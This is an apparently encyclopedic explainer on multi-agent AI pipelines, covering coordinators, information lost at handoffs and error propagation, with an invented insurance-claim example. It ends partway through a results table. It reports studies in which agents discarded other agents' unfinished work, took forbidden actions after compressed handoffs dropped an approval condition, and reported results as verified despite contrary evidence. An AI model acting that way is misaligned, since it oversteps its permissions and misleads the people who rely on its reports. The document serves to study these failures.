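# Multi-agent AI pipelines: intermediate judgments, coordinating agents and who answers for the result

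## What a coordinated pipeline of AI agents is

A multi-agent AI pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents each work on part of a task and pass on their findings until one of them, usually a coordinating agent, produces the result. Companies use such systems to research questions on the web, rewrite large programs and process insurance claims. In all of them, the result depends on intermediate judgments, which are conclusions that one component reaches and others use as premises. The component that produces the result often has not looked at the evidence behind it.

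### The parts

The basic part is a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that continues the text it receives, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and suppliers charge by the token. The model works only from what it learned in training and the text in front of it, which has a maximum length called the context window. A model "sees" a document when the document's text is in its context window.

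A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query, or a program that sends a payment. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the output to the model's context window.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the loop. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which begins with the task. The model picks an action based on that history, a(t) = π(h(t)), where π is the model's way of choosing. The environment returns an observation, o(t) = E(a(t)), and the software appends the action and observation to the history to form h(t+1). Once the history outgrows the context window,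 the software cuts part of it off, so a long-running agent can lose material it gathered earlier. By this definition, a system with a dozen tools that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent, because one model in one loop makes all the choices.

A specialist is an agent that handles one part of a task, with its own instructions, tools and context. The coordinator, also called the orchestrator or lead agent, assigns work to specialists, receives their findings and produces the result. It often calls a specialist the same way it calls any other tool. *Multi-agent delegation*, part of the documentation for Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, describes this arrangement. The developer lists the specialists with a short description of each, the software turns every entry into a tool, and the coordinator reads the descriptions to choose among them. The developer can also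 set how many recent messages from the conversation are sent with the task, but specialists that keep their own session on the server do not receive them. If a specialist fails, the coordinator receives the failure as tool output, and the user does not automatically see it.

### Who holds the plan

In some pipelines, code written in advance sets the order in which models and tools are used, and in others a model decides this as it works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the first kind workflows and the second kind agents. A workflow might always write an outline, check it against set criteria and then write the document. Anyone who reads the code knows before the run which component will do what.

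When a coordinator plans while running, nobody knows this until the task arrives. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a short teaching program, is a minimal example. Asked for a product description of a water bottle, the coordinating model proposed three versions, one technical, one emotional and one practical. The program then sent each version to a worker model, together with the original request and the guidelines for that version. No worker received another worker's draft. The program printed the three texts one after the other without having a model combine them, so it covers only the first half of what a coordinator does. Anthropic uses the term "workflow" loosely and applies it to this pattern too, although a model invents the subtasks.

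Since 2026 there has been a case in between in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, where the model can write a script that starts and directs the other agents, and ordinary software then runs it. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference as "who holds the plan". When the model coordinates turn by turn, every result enters a context window. A script instead keeps the intermediate results in its variables, and only the final answer enters the context of the model that wrote the script, so that model may never see the judgments its answer depends on.

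### Six arrangements, and who sees what

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT define five arrangements by how the agents are linked. The sequential chain, which is not one of the five, comes from the pattern Anthropic calls prompt chaining.

| Arrangement | Who passes text to whom | What each agent sees | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | Everything it has gathered, up to the limit of its context window | The agent |
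| Sequential chain | Each step to the next | Its own instructions and the previous step's output | The last step |
| Independent agents with an aggregator | Each agent to the aggregator | Its own part; the aggregator has all the outputs | The aggregator |
| Central coordinator | Coordinator to specialists and back | Specialists: their own assignments. Coordinator: all the findings | The coordinator |
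| Peer exchange | Every agent to every other | Its own work and the others' messages | Consensus after rounds of debate |
| Hybrid | As with a central coordinator, plus some links between specialists | Specialists: their assignments and some peers' messages. Coordinator: all the findings | The coordinator |

An aggregator and a coordinator are easy to confuse because both receive all the agents' outputs at the end. A coordinator also divides the work at the start and can go back to the specialists for another round. Kim and colleagues deliberately built the aggregator they tested to join the outputs without comparing them, so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. Other designs let the aggregator count votes.

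The coordinator's power is a separate design choice. According to Kim and colleagues, the designer must decide how the coordinator combines the findings, whether it may override a specialist, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when it stops. Two systems with identical diagrams can therefore work quite differently, because one may let the coordinator reject a specialist's finding while the other only lets it write the finding up.

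Adding agents to a pipeline also increases the number of model calls. If each of n specialists takes up to k steps in each of the coordinator's r rounds, the specialists can make up to r × n × k calls, compared with k for a single agent with the same limit. Three specialists with ten steps each and two rounds can make up to 60 calls, not counting the coordinator's own. Kim and colleagues measured whether the extra calls improve the answers and found that it depends heavily on the task.

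### A deployed system: Anthropic's Research feature

In June 2025, Anthropic described how its Research feature works. The feature answers a user's question by searching the web and any document stores the user has connected. It is a central-coordinator system with one extra stage at the end.

The lead agent first analyses the question, chooses an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside the context window, because the software truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Anthropic's engineers found that subagents needed this detail. When they let the lead agent give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's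 work on supply chains in 2025.

Each subagent runs its own loop of searching, assessing the results and refining the next query, then returns a condensed set of findings. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them midway because it waits for the whole batch to finish. The lead agent then combines the findings and decides whether to start another round. When it has enough, everything goes to a separate CitationAgent, which reads the documents and the report to find where citations belong.

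So the lead agent writes an answer about sources that, for the most part, only its subagents have read. The CitationAgent also reads the documents, but Anthropic describes its job as tying claims to sources and doesn't include judging whether the lead agent drew the right conclusion from the findings.

Anthropic reports that this design, with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation, but it does not give either score. If the figure is a relative gain, the score could have risen from 20% to 38% or from 45% to 86%, and a system that scores 38% would be a very different product from one that scores 86%.

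The gain also required many more tokens. By Anthropic's count, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times the tokens of a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information that is hard to locate, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. These figures suggest that much of the 90.2% gain may come from reading more, whether one agent or several do it. Anthropic comes close to this view when it writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. All the figures are the company's own and come from 2025 models that it has since replaced, so the general relation between token use and performance deserves more trust than any single number.

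### What changed in 2026

In the same account, Anthropic advised against using several agents for most programming, arguing that coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. A year later, the best-documented large deployment of several agents was for a programming job.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from its original 535,496 lines in one programming language to another. He used about 50 scripted workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak, and puts the cost at around $165,000 at list prices. In the typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The writing agent had the original file, the porting plan and its own reasoning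 in its context, while the reviewers saw only the changed code and an instruction to assume it was wrong.

Agents that exchanged no messages still interfered with each other. About two minutes into the main run, some of them issued commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes in the workspace all the agents shared. Sumner had the workflow rewritten to forbid such commands. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and having Claude adjust the process when something went wrong.

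This is a first-hand account by an interested party. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works for Anthropic, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The job was also unusually easy to check, because Bun's existing test suite had more than a million assertions that did not depend on the programming language. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which his team has since fixed. Someone researching an open question or settling an insurance claim has no comparable test suite.

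The tools that Sumner used are now a product. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic launches dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, reported the launch of a preview at the end of May. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session". That is one to two orders of magnitude more than the three to five in the Research feature in 2025, though this compares what one product can do with what another usually did. Anthropic moved the plan into a script because, according to its article *A harness for every task*, a model that has to plan and execute in the same context window can break down on long or massively parallel jobs.

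The insurer Allianz has used seven agents in Australia since July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoiled during a power cut, generally for no more than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows one claim through the system. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent checks that the policy includes food spoilage, the weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, and the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. The payout agent works out the amount. An audit agent then summarises all these decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment. The agents' work takes less than five minutes.

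Allianz still listed the seven agents among its applications in March 2026. In the same month, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gave the processing time as less than one day, down from around seven days. Allianz earlier wrote that a claims professional makes every payout decision, and later that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It does not say that the practice has changed. Allianz has automated more in its German pet insurance, where software that reads the invoice and compares it with the policy handled 49.7% of claims in 2025 without any human step.

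### An invented claim

In this invented example, an insurer's pipeline decides claims by itself. It has three specialist agents and a coordinator, and a household claim passes through them as follows.

A customer reports a ruined kitchen floor and uploads photographs, an invoice and a plumber's handwritten note. The document reader turns these files into a short record with the date, the cause of the damage and the amount. The coverage agent receives the record and the policy, and judges whether the policy covers the loss. The fraud agent receives the record and the customer's earlier claims, and judges whether the claim is genuine. The coordinator receives the record and the two findings. It pays if the policy covers the loss and the claim is genuine, and otherwise refuses.

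The payment thus depends on three judgments: that the reader agent has read the documents correctly, that the policy covers the loss, and that the claim is genuine. The second and third depend on the first, because the coverage agent and the fraud agent both work from the record. Neither can check the record against the documents, because neither has the files.

Suppose the policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The plumber wrote "burst joint, no long-term seepage". The document reader misses the "no" and records long-term seepage as the cause. The coverage agent correctly applies the exclusion to that record. The fraud agent finds nothing suspicious. The coordinator receives one negative finding, follows its rule and sends the customer a refusal.

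The insurer should have paid the customer. The document reader was not asked about coverage and did not refuse the claim. The coverage agent correctly answered the question it received. The coordinator issued the refusal, but it had never received the plumber's note, and its rule required it to refuse. People and institutions have to settle who at the insurer must answer for the refusal, but the first question is which component of the pipeline made the decision.

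## What is passed on at a handoff, and what is lost

In a handoff, one agent passes a judgment, a task or control to another. In the invented claim, the coverage agent never saw the plumber's note, only a record that gave "long-term seepage" as the cause of the damage. The record didn't show that the cause came from a single handwritten line, or that one missed word would reverse the outcome. The coverage agent therefore received a conclusion without the material anyone would need to question it.

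### The parts of a judgment

An intermediate judgment has four parts. The claim is what the component concluded, here that the cause was long-term seepage. The confidence is the probability the component assigns to that claim. The grounds are the evidence and reasoning behind it, here one line of handwriting. The scope is the question the component was answering and the material it looked at. Scope is easy to overlook. The fraud agent saw only the record and the customer's earlier insurance claims, so its "nothing suspicious" means only that the two are consistent, but a coordinator could take it to mean that the current insurance claim is genuine.

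A judgment is a claim, true or false, that another component relies on. Raw data, such as the photograph of the note, is not yet a conclusion. An instruction, such as "check this loss against the policy", can be unwise but not false, and an action, such as sending a payment, changes something outside the pipeline. The software does not always keep these apart, because all of them can reach an agent as text in its context window. For example, the instruction "Apply the seepage exclusion" includes an unstated judgment that the exclusion applies to the loss.

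Most handoffs contain only the claim. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the formats that agents use to exchange work. A tool call needs one set of arguments and a form field needs one value, so an agent that nearly chose another value produces the same output as an agent that had no doubt. The tidy format makes a shaky conclusion look reliable, as if someone had checked it. The paper calls this effect confidence laundering.

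### Returning a finding and transferring control

The developer documentation of LlamaIndex, a framework for building AI agents, shows two kinds of handoff with the same three agents, which research, write and review a report. In one, called AgentWorkflow, each agent can hand control to any agent the developer has listed for it. The research agent passes the job to the writing agent when it decides it is ready, and the writing agent can pass it on to the reviewer or back to the researcher. No single agent stays in charge throughout, and whichever agent is active can return control to the user.

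In the other arrangement, a coordinator keeps control and calls the specialists as tools, as in Genkit, so the result always comes back to the coordinator. The insurer's pipeline works this way. When control is transferred instead, the receiving agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. When a specialist only returns a finding, the coordinator can ask the specialist another question, but it has to identify from the finding that there is something to ask.

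A few lines of code determine what each agent receives. In LlamaIndex's example with a coordinator, the writing agent gets the research notes and any feedback, while the review agent gets only the text of the report. The reviewer can object to the structure or the style, but it can't check whether the notes support what the report says. The example is deliberately minimal, but people copy examples, and those who copy this one will have the same problem unless they add the notes to the reviewer's message.

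### The data processing inequality

A result from information theory limits what a later stage can know. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The information that Y holds about X is the difference:

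I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Now suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and that X affects Z only by way of Y. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Z holds no more information about X than Y does. If X is the true cause of the damage, Y is the document reader's record and Z is the coverage agent's finding, the coverage agent cannot recover what the record left out, however skilled it is.

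In a hypothetical set of claims that the coverage agent marks "yes, covered", the agent is 95% sure of half and 55% sure of the rest. Both figures are accurate, so the policy covers 75% of these claims on average. If the agent passes on only the "yes", the coordinator cannot tell the sure cases from the near-ties, and its uncertainty about whether the policy covers any given claim is 0.81 bits. If the agent also passes on its confidence, the average uncertainty drops to 0.64 bits. Leaving out the confidence therefore loses an average of 0.17 bits of information per claim.

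The inequality allows for loss but does not require it. A long note cut down to "burst joint, no long-term seepage" would have given the coverage agent all the information it needed about the cause.

Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let A be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the message a multi-agent system produces from C. Since M depends on A only through C, I(A;C) ≥ I(A;M). They also argue more directly that an agent with C could write M itself and then decide as the next agent would, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the multi-agent system's.

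A coordinator that receives only summaries therefore cannot recover a lost detail by reasoning longer, and neither could a stronger model. It has to go back to the source. Once the coordinator opens the plumber's note, its result no longer depends on the cause of the damage only through the record, so the condition for the inequality fails. The condition also fails when a specialist queries a database for information that C never contained. *PACE* (2026) lists parallel external tools and tasks that need partitioned contexts among the cases where several agents can avoid the limit.

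The limit comes from the size of the messages, not the number of agents. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) argues that if messages could be any length, a multi-agent system could pass on the whole context at every handoff and reproduce whatever a single agent does.

### Three yeses

In another invented claim, the document reader is 75% sure it has read the files correctly, the coverage agent is 75% sure the policy covers the loss, and the fraud agent is 75% sure the claim is genuine. Each passes on its best answer without its confidence level, so the coordinator receives three yeses and pays.

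If the three judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. Of 1,000 such payments, around 580 would rest on at least one false judgment. Independence is a strong assumption here, since two of the agents work from the third agent's record. Without it, the chance could be anywhere from 0.25, if no two judgments are ever wrong on the same claim, to 0.75, if all three are always wrong together. The coordinator cannot calculate any of these probabilities because it receives only three yes answers.

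Lawyers call this difficulty the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A claimant in a civil case usually has to prove each element on the balance of probabilities, which many people read as a probability above one half. If three independent elements each have a probability of 0.75, the claimant has proved every element, but the probability that all three are true is only about 0.42. Cohen concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability, and he proposed another scale on which a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part. That scale doesn't help an insurer count its wrong payments, because their frequency does follow the ordinary rules.

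Passing on the three numbers would help if they are accurate, though how a coordinator should combine them is a separate problem. But a bare score leaves out the alternatives. A coverage agent that receives only "Long-term seepage, 0.75" cannot tell that the rival reading was "no long-term seepage", or which file to open to settle it. A score can also lose its link to what it describes, which *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls structural flattening. For example, if a record has three fields and a single "confidence: 0.75" at the bottom, the reader cannot tell which field the score applies to.

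Some researchers want to bypass text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that a model's internal state reflects the alternatives it weighed and their relative probabilities, while the token it picks can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits. That limit applies to a single token, though, and an agent could use a few more to write the alternative down. In *LProp* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, an agent passes on a set of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the agent's internal state, and a small trained component adjusts the weights as new evidence comes in. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one model scored 0.83 with this method and 0.79 with the best of four rival ways of handling uncertainty. The models in these tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a supplier generally do not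 have.

### What measurements have found

On real tasks, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to pass something on or never knew it. To avoid this problem, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small artificial worlds, each with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without a note and in 95.8% with the designer's statement of the rules. Liu then compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each and left a 300-character note for the next.

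All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent that remembered its own attempts. Between 19% and 48% of the gain from remembering was lost when agents passed on notes instead. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four attempts.

The loss came mainly from repeated summarising. A new agent that received the complete record of the earlier attempts did about as well as the agent that had made them, so changing agents did not itself lower scores. On the ten worlds where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost most, it scored 1.65 out of 5 with ordinary notes. The score rose to 3.47 when the writer of each note could read the full record, even though the notes did not get longer, and to 4.29 when the record itself was passed on. For the weakest of the three models, reading the record recovered only 40% of the loss, compared with 70%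 and 82% for the other two.

Better instructions helped little. Liu asked the writers to revise the inherited note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, but neither helped nearly as much as reading the record. A correct fact usually survived from one note to the next, but a missing fact reappeared only about 15% of the time. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several attempts, and by then the notes have dropped the observations it needs. The experiments used puzzles, and Liu, the sole author, has not released the code and does not claim that losses on real work would be the same size. The practical lesson is still to write each summary from the source, not from the last summary, as the inequality suggests.

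A handoff can also include a finding but weaken its force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave a reviewing agent office tasks with an unmet condition, such as missing approval to send a file outside the company. They used only cases where the reviewer had spotted the problem. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent acted on it without seeing the underlying policy. When the researchers passed on the reviewer's finding directly, it kept its force every time. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs had weakened or lost it, and the acting agent took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality.

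Several of these handoffs came from prompts designed to create pressure, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary systems fail this way. The repair experiment is more informative. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, restored the full description of the condition, and ran each with two acting agents. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs, so a developer who looked only at the final action would have missed the fault.

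Sometimes information is lost in the software around the models. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems and found that this software had truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them. It cut the results at a fixed length, removing whatever was near the end, even though the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. In another set of runs, 98 of 554 worker agents passed on nothing at all, and the next stage treated the missing output as if they had found nothing. In a controlled test, truncation did not make the agent's answers worse as long as it had another way to reach the evidence, but the agent made up to 43% more tool calls to reach it.

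Information is also lost when a coordinator delegates to a specialist. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, includes a system whose coordinator delegates the coding. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had the name of a required data field but didn't pass it to the specialist that needed it. Among builds for one type of task, compliance review, those with this fault scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The missing field may not account for the whole gap, since those builds may also have been weaker in other ways.

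### Four faults at the handoff

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted such faults into types. Their annotators classified the errors in messages between agents in 824 logs from multi-agent systems, with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). The examples in this table come from the invented insurer.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Invented example |
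|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong intermediate result enters the chain and others reuse it | 36.8% | The record gives seepage as the cause when the plumber ruled it out |
| Data gap | The message lacks a detail, unit or condition | 29.1% | The record leaves out the date of the damage |
| Referential drift | Two agents use the same term for different things | 27.3% | "The joint" is under the sink for one agent and behind the wall for another |
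| Capability gap | An agent gets work that it is not suited to | 6.8% | The coordinator asks the fraud agent to interpret an exclusion |

The shares add up to 100%, so they show how the errors divide among the types, not how often handoffs fail. The types are also broader than "handoff fault" suggests. Signal corruption, the most common type, can start as an ordinary mistake inside one agent that the handoff then spreads, and a capability gap is a mistake in assigning the work. Only the data gap and referential drift, together 56.4% of the errors, are communication failures in the narrow sense.

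Lin and colleagues also built a remedy, a separate model that reads each outgoing message and decides whether to ask one of the agents a short question before the work continues. They trained it first on examples from a stronger model, then with rewards for questions that cleared up the problem and penalties for asking too often. They report accuracy gains of up to 4.69% across five benchmarks, with less than 10% added to time and cost. In the insurer's pipeline, such a model might have asked the document reader for the plumber's exact words, but only if something in the record indicated a problem.

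### Full traces or separate contexts

A more radical answer is to stop passing summaries. Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued for this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), which many developers read as a case against multi-agent systems in general. Yan imagines a coordinator building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. It gives the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first agent misinterprets its task and builds a background in the style of Super Mario, the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the coordinator has to combine two pieces that do not fit.

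According to Yan, copying the original request to both agents would not be enough, because in a real system the request has usually grown out of a long conversation and earlier tool calls, and any detail of these can affect how to read it. His first principle is therefore to share the full trace, the stored record of what each agent received, did and passed on. Even then, the bird and the background might clash in style, because two agents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices. This leads to his second principle, "Actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird chooses a style without stating it, so there is no stated judgment to pass on at the handoff. Yan's default was a single agent working through the task in order.

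The usual objection to passing on full traces is that they are expensive and distracting. Every agent that receives a trace has to process all of it, and models tend to work less well as their context fills up. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes systems that save money by having small models read the raw material while a larger one coordinates. Yan conceded part of this objection in the original article, noting that when Claude Code sends a subagent to investigate something, the investigation does not have to stay in the main agent's history. For very long tasks, he suggested using a model to compress the history, but warned that this was hard to get right. Compression also means relying on a summary again, with the losses that Liu later measured.

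The argument from the data processing inequality also assumes that an agent uses a long context as well as a short one, as Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their analysis, a single agent becomes less reliable with each step as its context grows, while a fresh agent starts with a short context but loses something at the handoff. Splitting the work is better once the first loss exceeds the second. They measured both losses on a bookkeeping task and correctly predicted that handing over every five steps would beat using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested only one model on one task, and did not test lengths near the predicted break-even point of 10 steps.

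By April 2026 Cognition had partly changed its position. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan writes that several agents now work well together as long as only one makes changes and the others advise or criticize. He still sees little use of systems in which many agents write at once. How much context to share depends on the job. When a smaller model consults a larger one, Cognition passes on the smaller model's full context, because the smaller model is bad at judging what matters. A reviewer of finished code does best with no shared context, since it has to work out what the code does without the author's assumptions. Yan reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes submitted by Devin, but he gives no figure for a reviewer that shares the context.

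Multi-agent pipelines are still weakest at handoffs. Yan writes that coordinating agents tend to assume that the agents under them have the same information they do, and that agents do not by default report discoveries that should change other agents' work.

As a less resource-intensive middle course, Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' working context and letting whoever writes the next summary read it. For the insurer, that could mean storing the plumber's note where the coverage agent can open it, and requiring the agent to do so before applying an exclusion.

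## How errors spread from one agent to the next

In the hypothetical insurance claim, the document reader missed the word "no", and no later component corrected the record, so the insurer refused a valid claim. A later component can correct a mistake it receives, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A long pipeline's reliability depends on how often each happens, and the best-known estimate leaves out correction.

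### Multiplying the steps

If each of a job's n steps goes right with probability p, the usual estimate is that the whole job goes right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step job goes right about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step job about 36%. By this estimate, an insurer that divided each claim among ten agents, each right 95% of the time, would get about four claims in ten wrong.

The estimate assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. It also assumes that every step is necessary, so a single wrong step makes the result wrong, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

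The chance that all ten steps in a pipeline go right equals the chance that the first does, times the chance that the second does given that the first did, and so on. Multiplying success rates measured separately for each step can give the wrong answer, because the true chance depends on how often the failures coincide. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

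### Testing the premises

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a company that makes tools for connecting programs, compared the formula with the results of 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated business systems in which an agent had to do tasks such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, and they joined up to 20 tasks into a chain. The model gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them one at a time. The formula therefore predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. For all 19 models together, the formula predicted 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. These pooled figures leave out two of the eleven full-length chains, which no model passed. Including them lowers the actual rate to 60.9%.

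Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the last task in a chain and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so not every step had to succeed. The other likely reason is that errors are not independent, because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a simulated system tends to succeed at the later ones. Wan and colleagues do not say how much each reason contributes. They tested single agents, so their result is evidence against the formula as a general law but does not give a figure for a pipeline with handoffs.

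Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more mistakes when it sees its own past mistakes in its context. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context weakened the effect and let the models work correctly for longer, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on distant steps. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. A specialist that starts with a fresh context should be less exposed to this effect because it doesn't see the earlier failed attempts, but it still receives the wrong conclusion.

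The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It adds that long runs tend to end either well or in complete derailment, rather than declining more gently than the model implies. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which way a run will end.

The third premise, that nobody repairs anything, seems close to true in one set of runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents did respond in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error.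 The new plans typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

These runs can't show how often agents repair errors, however, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. A run that succeeded after an agent repaired an error would not be in the sample. Even among the failures, they found a few runs in which the agents had repaired one genuine error and then failed because of another. A language model did all the annotation, and no human has checked a sample of it.

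The study gives some idea of how far different mistakes travel. In the larger of its two collections, a fabricated fact typically reached the failed result after five steps, and a misread observation after eight and a half. The second figure comes from only ten cases, but it is relevant here because the document reader's "long-term seepage" is a misread observation.

### Harm and repair

A better estimate keeps track of both directions. Let c be the chance that the current answer is right. The harm rate h is the chance that the next stage spoils a right answer, and the repair rate r is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. After the next stage, the chance of a right answer is

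c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

The first term counts right answers that the stage keeps, and the second counts wrong answers that it corrects. When r = 0, only the first term remains, and applying it at each stage gives the power law again.

The table uses invented rates, with h = 0.05 throughout. One more stage with r = 0.30 lowers 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.918.

| Stages added | Start at 0.95, no repair | Start at 0.95, r = 0.30 | Start at 0.60, r = 0.30 |
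|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.918 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 0.883 | 0.787 |
| 9 | 0.599 | 0.859 | 0.852 |

With repair, the good start and the poor start soon reach nearly the same share of correct answers. That share, c, stops changing when each stage spoils as many answers as it repairs, that is, when ch = (1 − c)r. Solving for c gives r/(r + h), here 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. Each stage closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap to that value, here 35%.

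Lengthening a chain therefore helps only while its accuracy c is below r/(r + h), which means that the repair rate r divided by the harm rate h must exceed c/(1 − c). The repair rate must be more than 1.5 times the harm rate at an accuracy of 0.60, and more than 19 times at 0.95. In a pipeline that already works well, it therefore matters more that a reviewer leaves right answers alone than that it finds many faults. At an accuracy of 0.95, a reviewer that spoils 5% of right answers would have to repair more than 95% of wrong ones to improve the pipeline, while one that spoils 1% would need to repair only a little over 19%.

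Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published the same formula for a single model that answers a question repeatedly. They took the two rates, under other names, from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They estimated the rates from one round of correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted closely across eight models and eight sets of questions. When they changed the starting accuracy, the models still converged on the same final value. These were older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, correcting their own answers, so the predictions may not fit as closely for a pipeline of different agents.

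In a pipeline, the rates are unlikely to stay constant. Early stages fix the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones to later stages. An error can also become harder to recognise as agents rewrite it, so *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models the spread of errors with a different probability at each handoff. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a continuous scale, rather than a division into right and wrong, to measure how strongly each agent responds to misleading information. It then combines these responses along the links between agents. Its predictions depend on how the agents are linked, where the error enters and which agent's output counts as the result.

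The formula also assumes that every stage works on the same answer and could improve it. The insurer's coverage agent cannot see the plumber's note, so its repair rate for a misread cause is close to zero.

### Three stages, eight combinations

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repair and harm in pipelines of three agents. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers the same question after receiving the planner's answer, and a critic gives the final answer after receiving both of theirs. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model in eight combinations. The paper identifies the Claude model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the model descriptions but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the results, so it is unclear which one produced the scores.

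The questions came from AGIEval (263 questions from standardised exams), PythonIO (127 on programming) and LogiQA (283 on logic). Barrak ran every combination in two versions. In the simple version, each agent passed its answer to the next agent, which gave a new answer. In the structured version, the agents had the three roles and a fixed format for handoffs, and the software stored each stage's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the simple version, then for the structured one.

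| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
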